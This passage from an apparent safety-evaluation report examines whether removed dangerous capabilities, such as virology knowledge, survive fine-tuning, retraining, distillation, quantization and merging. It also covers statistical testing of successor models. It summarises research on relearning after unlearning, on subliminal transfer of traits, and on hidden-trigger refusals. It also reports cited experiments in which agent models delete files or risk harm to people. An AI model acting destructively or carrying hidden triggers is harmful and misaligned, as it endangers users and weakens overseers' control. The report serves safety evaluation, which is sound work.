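The protein study also suggests that harmless updates can partly undo filtering. The researchers trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements to predict how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The training included no viruses, but the model's predictions for viral proteins improved too, from a correlation of 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model's score before any such training, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests.

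An unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed well ahead of the filtered one, so the filter still had an effect. But a similar update could take a successor past the credit's threshold.

Harmless data mattered here and not in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably because the encyclopedia text had little to do with the missing capability, while the protein data used permitted examples to teach the skill being tested. A reviewer should therefore ask what an update trains the model to do, as well as what subjects it covers. Customer-service transcripts are unlikely to help a chatbot with virology, but thousands of worked examples of planning experiments on harmless bacteria might, so an update like that should not pass without a test.

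It is harder to judge whether the inability survives reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate. The model produces much of its own training material, so a reviewer cannot simply search a fixed dataset. Roland and colleagues say they do not know how their method interacts with reinforcement learning from human feedback or with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They think either could strengthen or weaken the separation between capabilities. Rathi and Radford offer some reassurance about instruction tuning, since their largest filtered models still scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions afterwards. There seems to be no comparable measurement for reinforcement learning on a filtered model, so a long run should be followed by at least a short test, even if none of the tasks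 concern the missing subject.

### Counting hazardous tokens in an update

Continued training may involve billions of tokens, too many for anyone to read. A developer can still estimate how much hazardous text got through. Suppose an update contains 20 billion tokens, and sampling suggests that 0.02% of it is hazardous text that the filter missed:

20,000,000,000 × 0.0002 = 4,000,000 tokens

The developer can compare this with the amount of training that it took to restore a missing capability in experiments.

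| Model | Relevant text used in the experiment | Result | 4 million tokens as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered | 300 million tokens | Model resisted | 1.3% |
| Shilov and colleagues, weaker filter | 85 million tokens | Capability restored | 4.7% |
| Shilov and colleagues, unlearned | 13 million tokens | Capability restored | 31% |

For a filtered model, 4 million tokens looks like a small amount, so it is reasonable to consider a short test before a full retest. For an unlearned model, it is close to the amount that restored the capability, and the other 19.996 billion tokens might also weaken the inability.

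The comparison is only a guide, partly because the 0.02% is hard to establish. If a developer checks 1,000 random documents and finds nothing hazardous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean 60 million hazardous tokens, assuming documents of similar length. To show that the rate is below 0.02%, the developer would have to check about 15,000 documents and find nothing hazardous.

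The experiments also differ from a real update. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on an even mixture of biology and other text, while a real update would scatter the 4 million tokens among billions of others. Spreading them out might weaken their effect, but the surrounding text might include permitted biology that makes them easier to learn from. The text that gets past a filter is also unlikely to be typical of the subject. It may be vague and useless, or valuable but written in unfamiliar vocabulary.

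Shilov and colleagues stopped when their models had caught up with an unfiltered one, but a successor could exceed the credit's threshold long before that. Hazardous tokens also add up over successive updates, and five updates like this one would contain 20 million.

### Retraining from scratch

A model retrained from scratch inherits no suppressed knowledge that a later update could revive. The developer carries over only the training recipe, so the predecessor's test results, which describe discarded parameters, don't apply to the new model.

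A training recipe is good evidence if it produces much the same model every time. Roland and colleagues repeated most of their training runs three times with different random starting points. In one experiment, their filtered 800-million-parameter models had as much knowledge of the excluded subjects as an ordinary model has after 85% of its training, with an uncertainty of only about one percentage point across the three runs. This supports carrying the credit over, after a short test, when a developer repeats a recipe at the same model size and on similar data.

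Developers usually retrain to get a larger model trained on more text, which changes how much hazardous material gets through even if the filter is identical. If 0.1% of the available text is hazardous and the filter misses 1% of that, the hazardous text that gets through equals 0.001% of the available text, so doubling the available text doubles the amount missed.

| | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
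| Training text | 500 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Hazardous text before filtering | 500 million tokens | 15 billion tokens |
| Hazardous text the filter misses | 5 million tokens | 150 million tokens |

With the same miss rate, the successor would be trained on 30 times as much hazardous text, or 150 million tokens instead of 5 million. That is more than the 85 million tokens that restored biology knowledge in Shilov and colleagues' small filtered model. To keep the amount at 5 million, the developer would have to cut the miss rate from 1% to about 0.03%.

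In both models, however, hazardous text makes up the same share of the training data, one token in 100,000. What a model learns from that text could depend on its share or on its total amount. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious text in a model's training data. The number of planted examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If dangerous knowledge works the same way, the total matters rather than the share, and larger models need better filters. The analogy isn't exact, because attackers design their text to have an effect and most leaked text is ordinary writing.

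### How filtering performs in larger models

Experiments on filtering are more encouraging than the poisoning research. Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so those models presumably also saw more medical text that the imperfect filter had missed. Filtering still became more effective as model size increased.

Filtering out single tokens weakened the model on the filtered subject far more than filtering out whole documents. The largest model matched an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing when tokens were removed, and about one thirtieth when documents were removed. A successor could therefore have a much weaker inability than its predecessor if the developer switched from filtering tokens to filtering documents, even with the same definition of what to remove.

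Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap widens. A small model improves on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from permitted text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement on a subject comes from specialist knowledge, which a filtered model cannot get. This is plausible, but their experiments on size used accurately labelled data, so the results support filtering as a method without showing what happens when a filter misses more and more text.

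In the protein study, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models also widened with size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Filtering prevented most, but not all, of the improvement, so a larger successor could cross the old threshold even with the same filter.

A developer also has to measure again how much fine-tuning it takes to recover the missing knowledge, because the amount may change from one version to the next. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, but in the protein study they needed more. The two results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more original training, while the protein researchers gave every model the same amount.

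In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the advantage of filtering over unlearning also depended on the filtering method. Restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Describing a model only as "filtered" is therefore too vague to justify a credit.

### Limiting the damage from missed text

Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parameters can reduce the harm from dangerous text that wasn't labelled as such. Shilov and colleagues call their version of this method *selective gradient masking*. It switches off the removable parameters during training on text known to be safe, and lets unlabelled text change any parameter.

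The advantage is that deleting the reserved parameters also removes much of what the model learned from hazardous text that the filter missed. Once these parameters have specialised in the hazardous subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the model. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, tried to remove the Spanish, and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. They defined leakage as:

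leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one case, a model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000. Its leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. Under ordinary filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from every missed token as usual. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

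If a leakage of 0.007 applied to the retrained successor above, its 150 million missed tokens would have the effect of about 1 million. Nobody has shown that it would apply. The leakage was measured in tiny models, and Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary biology. Roland and colleagues provide some support from larger models and more realistic subjects. When they left half the training data unlabelled, models with removable modules knew as much about the excluded subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtered models knew as much as an ordinary model does after 85%. Removable modules therefore did clearly better than filtering, but the models that had them were still far from unable in those subjects.

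These results could eventually support carrying a credit to a larger successor trained by the same masking method. They do not help a developer who switches from filtering to masking between versions, because the inability then has a new cause that needs its own demonstration. Evidence from working products is also missing, since Roland and colleagues describe their research as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to production models.

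### Working out what was removed

Even if a filter removes all the text it targets, a sufficiently capable successor might work out the missing knowledge from what remains. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran a similar test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They made three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and then gave them programming problems that called for those algorithms. The models could run code and received feedback on failed attempts.

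Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with lower difficulty ratings and none of the six with higher ones. Unlearning may leave traces, so the models probably remembered some of these algorithms rather than reinventing them. But the models were also small, so their failures are weak evidence about what a leading model could do.

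A developer could weaken a designed inability by improving a successor's reasoning, even without adding any text on the missing subject. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. Without hints, the version trained to reason at length succeeded in 30% of its attempts, and the ordinary version in 7%. With step-by-step hints, the reasoning version succeeded in 73%.

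The danger probably depends on the subject. A model can derive an algorithm by reasoning and check it by running a program, and it can find software flaws in much the same way. Many facts in virology come from laboratory measurements that reasoning cannot replace, though a strong model might fill some gaps from neighbouring fields. A credit for missing factual knowledge should therefore hold up better when reasoning improves than a credit for missing skill in cyberattacks.

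Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if very capable models could overcome it, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, giving monitoring systems more to detect. One reply in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, says that a model that has to rederive virology must use computation that a model with the knowledge would not need.

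Both are good reasons to filter, but they support a control argument. If a successor can do the dangerous task by reasoning for longer, the inability is gone, however much computing that takes and however visible the reasoning is. A developer who improves a model's reasoning, or gives it more computing for each answer, should test it on problems that require the missing knowledge, with as much computing as users will have. On questions that test only recall, the successor could score as low as before even if it can now do the task.

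The published experiments on filtered language models described here go up to about 7 billion parameters. If a successor is much larger than that, or reasons much better than its predecessor, an unchanged filter is a good reason to expect the inability to persist, but the developer needs a full retest before relying on the inability.

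## When the successor is distilled, compressed or merged

A developer who fine-tunes or retrains a model can search the new training data for the missing subject. That search is less reliable after distillation, because the successor learns from another model's answers, which may carry information that a reader can't see. If the developer compresses a model or averages its parameters with another model's, there may be no new training data to search.

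### How distillation works

To distill a model, the developer picks a teacher model, a student model and a set of prompts. The teacher answers the prompts, the developer usually discards wrong or malformed answers, and the student trains on the rest until it gives similar answers. Companies often do this to get a smaller model that costs less to run. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developer used it to teach reasoning to smaller Qwen and Llama models.

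In *sequence distillation*, the student sees only the text of the teacher's answers. In *logit distillation*, it also sees how probable the teacher considered the alternatives. If the teacher gave "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 6%, the first kind of student sees only "Paris" and the second sees both figures. A common measure of the second student's error at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

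error = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) ÷ q(token))

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The error is zero when the two models agree exactly.

The prompts matter because a teacher model's answers to questions about refunds will contain little of its virology knowledge. The student's starting parameters also matter, because a student that has already been trained may keep most of its existing knowledge through distillation, while random parameters contain no knowledge at the start.

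### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much a student model's starting parameters matter. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. Korean stood in for a dangerous capability, so the English-only model represented perfect removal. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and one with random starting parameters, to imitate the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages. Both students came to match the English-only model almost exactly.

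Next, the team trained all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and recorded the best result an attacker could have got. The formerly bilingual student recovered its Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The same happened with 300-million-parameter models that were supposed to be unable to multiply or divide. A reviewer who compared only the two students' answers would have given both the same credit.

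The student learns from the unlearned teacher's predictions and does not receive its parameters, where the teacher's Korean may survive. If those predictions are uninformative on Korean text, a fresh student has nothing to learn Korean from. Experiments with teachers that had gone through three real unlearning methods confirmed this. The fresh students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

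The weakest result came from a teacher that still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. The best arithmetic teacher solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively. A student can still learn any ability that an imperfectly unlearned teacher still shows.

Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

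damaged parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the model is damaged, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. More damage made relearning slower, but repairing the model then took more computing. At the method's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% as much computing.

The method did less well in a test on actual hazardous knowledge. When the team applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, relearning on the WMDP questions slowed, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team had to keep α at 0.25, because at 0.6 the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, down from 55% originally. They blame the small amount of repair data, 0.015% of what Google had used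 for pretraining. That is plausible, but a model can't be credited for a better repair that a richer developer might have managed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 on *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher model's answers pass traits to a student model even though no reader would find those traits in the answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continued lists of random numbers. The experimenters threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

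The transfer worked reliably on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and less consistently on openly available models. It also worked mainly when teacher and student shared a starting model. This may be because the two are then so similar that any adjustment that makes the student reproduce the teacher's numbers also reproduces some of what made the teacher love cats.

Nief and colleagues found further limits in students trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the top of each conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Llama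 3.1 showed no effect at all. Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is unstable, but they could not examine OpenAI's models, where it was strongest, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

Less artificial experiments have since found that habits can pass between different models. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions would do. They had it write plans for harmless tasks and removed every plan that mentioned deletion. A student built from the same starting model and trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A Qwen student's average rate also rose, from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of its three training runs produced a rate below the original model's.

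*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used two versions of Qwen3-32B as teachers, one made more willing to risk harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other made less willing. Both gave correct answers to ordinary science and reasoning questions. After training on these answers, students built on Granite, a different model, avoided the harmful option in 28% of test scenarios if they had learned from the first teacher and 52% if they had learned from the second. Leaving out of training the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have continued differently cut this gap from 23.5 points to 9.5. Teachers built on a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and hardly any on Granite students.

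### Whether knowledge passes the same way

Those traits are all inclinations. The students could already name a cat or delete a file, and distillation only changed how often they did so. A model with no knowledge of virology would have to learn a large body of facts, which is much more information to transmit through a list of numbers.

Mansurov and colleagues come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned teacher models on the questions from two science tests, had each teacher write 3,000 number sequences, and trained student models on the numbers alone. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the students gained 3.2 percentage points on average. But the smallest student still gained 2 points when its teacher had never trained on the test. With a teacher that had, it gained only 1.5 points more, or three more correct answers out of 198. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the equivalent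 difference was 8.9 points, which is more convincing.

Most of these results come from a single training run, and the students belonged to the same model families as their teachers. Some of the gain may also reflect skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of science. So there is little evidence that anyone could transmit virology knowledge through numbers, but the ARC result is large enough that a reviewer shouldn't treat a text search that finds nothing as proof that nothing passed from teacher to student.

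What a student inherits also depends on the kind of distillation. The same team trained teachers to refuse any request containing a hidden trigger. Students trained only on the teachers' text learned almost none of this behaviour. One student trained by logit distillation on ordinary questions refused 85.5% of triggered requests, though its training data contained no examples of this. The record of a distilled model should therefore state whether the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities, since these can carry behaviour that never appeared in the training text.

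### Four kinds of distilled successor

A reviewer can sort distilled successors by asking whether the teacher has an inability credit and whether the student started from random parameters.

| | Fresh student | Already trained student |
|---|---|---|
| **Credited teacher** | The credit can carry over after a short test | The student needs a credit from its own starting model, otherwise a full retest |
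| **Uncredited teacher** | The old credit does not carry over, and the developer must demonstrate the inability anew | The student's own credit may survive a short test if the teacher's text passes inspection |

When a credited teacher is distilled into a fresh student, the developer should show that the student's starting parameters were random and that the prompts, along with any ordinary text mixed into the training, went through the original filter. Lee and colleagues' fresh student saw plenty of Korean but learned only to imitate the teacher's predictions about it. If they had also trained it to predict the Korean text itself, it would have learned Korean. If the teacher's inability came from unlearning, the student's may well be harder to reverse, but to claim that, the developer has to measure how much training the student needs to relearn the ability.

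A teacher model's credit for a designed inability counts for much less if the student was already trained before distillation. Suppose a developer distils V1, the invented chatbot with no knowledge of virology, into a model downloaded from the internet. The result may answer like V1 and fail the same questions, yet still know the virology it learned from unfiltered text. Its low scores are weak evidence that it lacks this knowledge unless the testers also fine-tune it to try to draw the knowledge out.

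When a teacher model that has no credit for an inability trains a student from scratch, the student learns only from the teacher's answers and any text that accompanies them. Any inability in the student therefore comes from filtering that material. This could be a good way to build a small model without virology knowledge, but the developer would be asking for a new credit.

The fourth case will probably be common. V1's developer might want to improve its reasoning with worked solutions from a stronger, unfiltered model. V1's inability is still a reason to expect low virology scores, so the reviewer has to judge whether the new text has weakened it. The reviewer needs to be more cautious if the two models share a starting point. An unlearned model differs only slightly from its original, so training it on text from the original meets the main condition for subliminal learning. There seems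 to be no published test of whether the missing knowledge returns this way. Since even unrelated fine-tuning can bring it back, the developer should run a full retest.

### Checking text written by an unfiltered model

The ancestry entry in the baseline record should already name the model that wrote each batch of synthetic text, and the developer should add the prompts. The original filter can then screen both prompts and answers, but the developer needs to measure its miss rate again, because a filter built to recognise scientific papers may overlook a short, clear explanation in plain language. Such an explanation could teach a student model more than the paper would.

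Screening has limits even when it works as intended. Dang and colleagues had an AI auditor read every plan that passed their keyword filter. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students were no less destructive afterwards. The keyword filter may have helped to pass on the habit. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the harmless teachers' plans, so the students trained on a different selection of tasks, which inspecting the surviving plans one by one would not reveal.

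A comparison student can detect what inspection misses. The developer trains a second copy of the student on the same prompts, answered by a credited teacher, and gives both copies the same virology tests. Dang and colleagues used a similar control, in which the teacher was trained on the same tasks but with reversible actions instead of destructive ones. Its student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. With the destructive teacher, the student's rate rose from 1.2% to 35.5%, so part of that rise came from the format of the plans and most of it from the teacher's habit.

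Results can also vary widely between runs. Three students trained by the same recipe chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of tasks. The developer must therefore test the student it intends to release, because a good result from another student trained the same way could be luck.

### Storing parameters at lower precision

Developers often quantize a finished model, rounding its parameters to a small set of values. This can undo unlearning, even though it seems harmless and OpenAI's presumption for derived models covers it.

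Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the team stored the models' parameters in 4 bits each, the average was 83%.

The reason is the size of the rounding step:

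step = largest parameter ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest parameter is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved one parameter from 30 to 34. At 4 bits both values round to 25, which erases the change, but at 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 34.4. Unlearning usually makes very small changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues note that it typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 at the peak of Llama 3 8B's training. At 4 bits, many of the unlearned model's parameters therefore round to the same values as the original's.

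The Harry Potter results show the effect clearly. The first two columns measure how closely the model reproduces the books' text, and the last two measure its knowledge of related material it was allowed to keep.

| Model | Books' text, full precision | Books' text, 4 bits | Permitted knowledge, full precision | Permitted knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
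| Trained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Unlearned, first method | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Unlearned, second method | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |

At 8 bits, both unlearned models stayed within a point of their full-precision scores on the books' text. The model trained without the books had nothing to recover, and its score barely changed even at 4 bits. This is encouraging for inabilities that come from filtering, although the team left the books out of fine-tuning but not pretraining.

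Later work shows that the outcome depends on the unlearning method. In a comparison in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), one method's score for forgotten material rose from 0 to 71 when the model was compressed to 4 bits, while the scores of another method, RMU, fell. *KUDA* (2026) and *RA²* (2026) introduce methods whose results on hazardous-knowledge questions stayed close to the uncompressed model's at 8 and 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes concentrating the unlearning in a small add-on.

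Zhang and colleagues largely prevented the recovery by making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In one case, however, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

A developer who used unlearning to remove a capability should therefore repeat the tests at every precision they plan to release. If the developer instead filtered the training data, a short test at the new precision is probably enough.

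### Why a smaller successor may be no safer

Compressing a model can make it more harmful even as it becomes less capable in other ways. After compression, the second unlearned model in the table retained less of the permitted material and reproduced far more of the books. *DurableUn* (2026) reports a similar pattern across seven unlearning methods. The method that forgot best at full precision was the most fragile, by a factor of 18.9. The models' performance on permitted material hardly changed, so a general benchmark would not have detected the problem.

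Smaller students can also pick up more from a teacher. In Mansurov and colleagues' number experiment, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student gained 6.3 points on ARC-Challenge, twice as much as the 1.7-billion-parameter student, though it started from a much lower score. And small models can behave worse to begin with. When Dang and colleagues let models carry out their plans, the original 3-billion-parameter Llama irreversibly destroyed something in 25% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

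A smaller model takes less compute to retrain and can run on more people's computers. Smaller size is good evidence of a weaker capability only if the developer has measured that capability with the same elicitation it used on the predecessor.

### Merging a credited model with another

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, most simply by averaging them:

merged parameters = λ × model A + (1 − λ) × model B

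The models normally share a design and a starting model. Developers merge to combine skills, such as programming and mathematics, without further training.

No published experiment seems to merge a model that has a designed inability with one that has the missing capability. Averaging a model's parameters equally with those of its unlearned version would keep only half of the change that unlearning made. Similarly, averaging V1 with a copy fine-tuned on virology would bring in half of the change from fine-tuning. Half of a change to the parameters need not mean half of the capability, so only a test could show how much came back.

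The available experiments concern easier cases. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with their base models in varying proportions. Scores on hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, at 60–62% for a Qwen model, but both parents already had that knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model alone. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that neither parent had.

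Evidence on whether merging revives lost knowledge is mixed. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models tend to retain the base model's knowledge well because their parameters stay close to the base model's. That is a drawback if the base model has the dangerous capability. But when *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) averaged a Qwen programming model with its base, the merged model recovered little of what the programming model had forgotten. The two sets of parameters may have drifted too far apart for averaging to work.

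If either parent of a merged model lacks a credit, the reviewer should withdraw the credit and require a full retest. If both parents are light fine-tunes of the same credited model, a short test may be enough, as long as the developer counts the training of both together. V1's record requires a review after 20 million tokens of biology text. Two fine-tunes with 12 million tokens each would be under that limit, but merging them would bring the total to 24 million, which exceeds it.

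## The short test that stands in for a full retest

The short test is for successors where the cause of the inability seems intact, but the change may have weakened it. Examples are a light fine-tune of a filtered model, a fresh student distilled from a credited teacher, and a merge of two credited fine-tunes. The developer checks the successor's ancestry and data against the baseline record, compares its benchmark scores with the predecessor's, and tries to train the missing capability back in with a small relearning trial.

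### Checking ancestry and data

The developer checks each entry in the baseline record and notes which review conditions the successor has triggered. For V1, the invented chatbot without virology knowledge, this includes adding up all the biology text used since V1 and measuring the filter's miss rate on each new source.

This check comes first because a good test score cannot make up for failing it. The FDA applies the same rule to medical devices. Under its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer first assesses whether a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If so, the manufacturer needs a new clearance even if every routine test succeeds. Otherwise, testing has to confirm that judgement, and the manufacturer must reconsider it if any result is unexpected. Similarly, if the developer finds that the successor was trained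 on an unfiltered dataset, low virology scores should not be enough to keep the credit.

The FDA also tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes separately and together. Model releases often bundle several changes. For example, a search tool might let the successor find a virology paper, and a higher limit on how much text it can read at once might let it combine fifty of them.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

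Suppose the predecessor and the successor each answer 30% of 400 virology questions correctly. The developer runs an ordinary significance test, finds no significant difference and concludes that nothing has changed.

Finding no significant difference between the two models doesn't show that they are equally good. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming they are and looks for strong evidence against it, which is hard to get with only 400 questions. If the successor's true score had risen from 30% to 35%, the test would miss the rise about two times in three at the usual 5% level. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that such a result fits both a true match and an experiment that was too small. Even on a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library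 for comparing models.

Drug researchers faced this problem when they wanted to show that a new treatment, perhaps one with fewer side effects, was not unacceptably worse than an old one. Their solution was the *non-inferiority trial*, which Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass*. The researchers choose a margin in advance, assume the new drug is worse by more than that margin, and must gather enough evidence to reject that assumption.

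For an inability credit, "worse" means a higher score, so the developer has to show that any rise is smaller than the margin. Under this rule, a test with too few questions fails instead of passing. The EU Code's light benchmark test, with its "negligible margin of error", must follow the same rule to support an inability credit.

### How many questions the comparison needs

The developer calculates the largest rise that is still plausible given the results:

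upper bound = observed rise + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

*p₁* and *p₂* are the two models' scores, and *n* is the number of independent questions each model answers. The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% confidence bound, because only a rise matters. If both models score 30% on 400 questions, the upper bound is about 5.3 points. With a margin of 3 points, the successor does not pass, even though the scores are identical.

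| Questions for each model | Upper bound if both score 30% | Chance of meeting a 3-point margin if there is truly no rise |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.3 points | 24% |
| 1,260 | 3.0 points | 50% |
| 2,900 | 2.0 points | 80% |

About 1,260 questions are enough to pass if the observed scores match. But observed scores vary randomly, so a developer who uses that many has a 50% chance of passing with an unchanged successor. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,900 questions.

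The developer can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same questions and subtracting the results question by question. Some questions are hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free". If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the number of questions needed, to about 630 if the scores match or 1,440 for an 80% chance. With 400 questions, the upper bound would still be 3.8 points.

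Comparing the two versions question by question may help less with a designed inability. A model that lacks the knowledge gets most of its correct answers by luck, and if two models guess independently, their results are uncorrelated and pairing them doesn't reduce the noise. Pairing may help more after a light fine-tune, since the new version may repeat many of its parent's guesses. The developer should run a pilot to measure the correlation between the two versions' results before deciding how many questions to write.

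Asking each question several times also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In a 198-question example from Miller, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the developer can see the probability a model gives to the correct answer, using that probability as the score removes the noise from varying answers.

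Rewording questions is a poor substitute for writing new ones. The formula assumes independent questions, but a model's answers to ten questions about one paper tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the margin of error on one reading test, which would take nine times as many questions to offset. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a margin test for grouped data.

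### Choosing the margin

Schumi and Wittes describe one way to choose a margin. Researchers estimate how much better the old drug is than a placebo and allow the new drug to lose only a fraction of that benefit. For a filtered model, the corresponding benefit is the gap between its score and an unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter produced a gap of 11.9 points with the options hidden. A developer who wanted to keep three quarters of that gap would set the margin at about 3 points. A more cautious developer would start from the smallest gap consistent with the data, which is about 8 points for the 1,076 questions in that test, and set the margin at 2. A margin of 12 points would be useless because the unfiltered model could meet it.

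None of this shows that a 3-point rise is harmless. On four-option questions, a model gains 3 points by learning about 4 more answers in every 100. Whether those answers matter depends on the argument in the baseline record that connects the score to real danger.

A successor can meet the margin even if its score has clearly risen. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, found detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points for four models, all within its 10-point margin. The developer should therefore report the observed rise and the upper bound as well as the pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of fixing one beforehand. That is informative in research, but it would let a developer seeking a credit declare whatever margin resulted to be acceptable.

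The successor must also stay below the fixed threshold in the baseline record, which for V1 is 30% including the margin of error. Suppose a new prompting method raises the scores of both V1 and its successor to 35%. The comparison shows no rise, but both models are over the threshold, so V1 has lost its credit too.

### Making sure the comparison can fail

Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial so badly organised that both groups receive the same mixture of the two drugs. The groups then do equally well, so the new drug appears non-inferior. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that even if only 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An AI developer could make a mistake as extreme as the one Schumi and Wittes imagine by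 loading the wrong file and comparing V1 with itself. More plausibly, a badly formatted prompt could push both models' scores down to guessing level.

The remedy is to include a model that should fail the test by scoring higher than V1. V1's developer already has one, the copy that scored 33% after training on 250 million tokens of virology papers. If that copy does no better than V1 on the new test, something is wrong with the test. The copy needs secure storage because it has part of the capability the developer removed.

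In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used this approach to measure how fine-tuning changed the way models tend to behave. The models trained on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers, so Kaplan could check that the test detected the change. Kaplan also compared each model with itself, using two separate sets of answers. On one group of questions, the test wrongly found a difference in 2 of 40 such comparisons, which matches the expected 5% error rate. A developer can compare V1 with itself in the same way at little expense.

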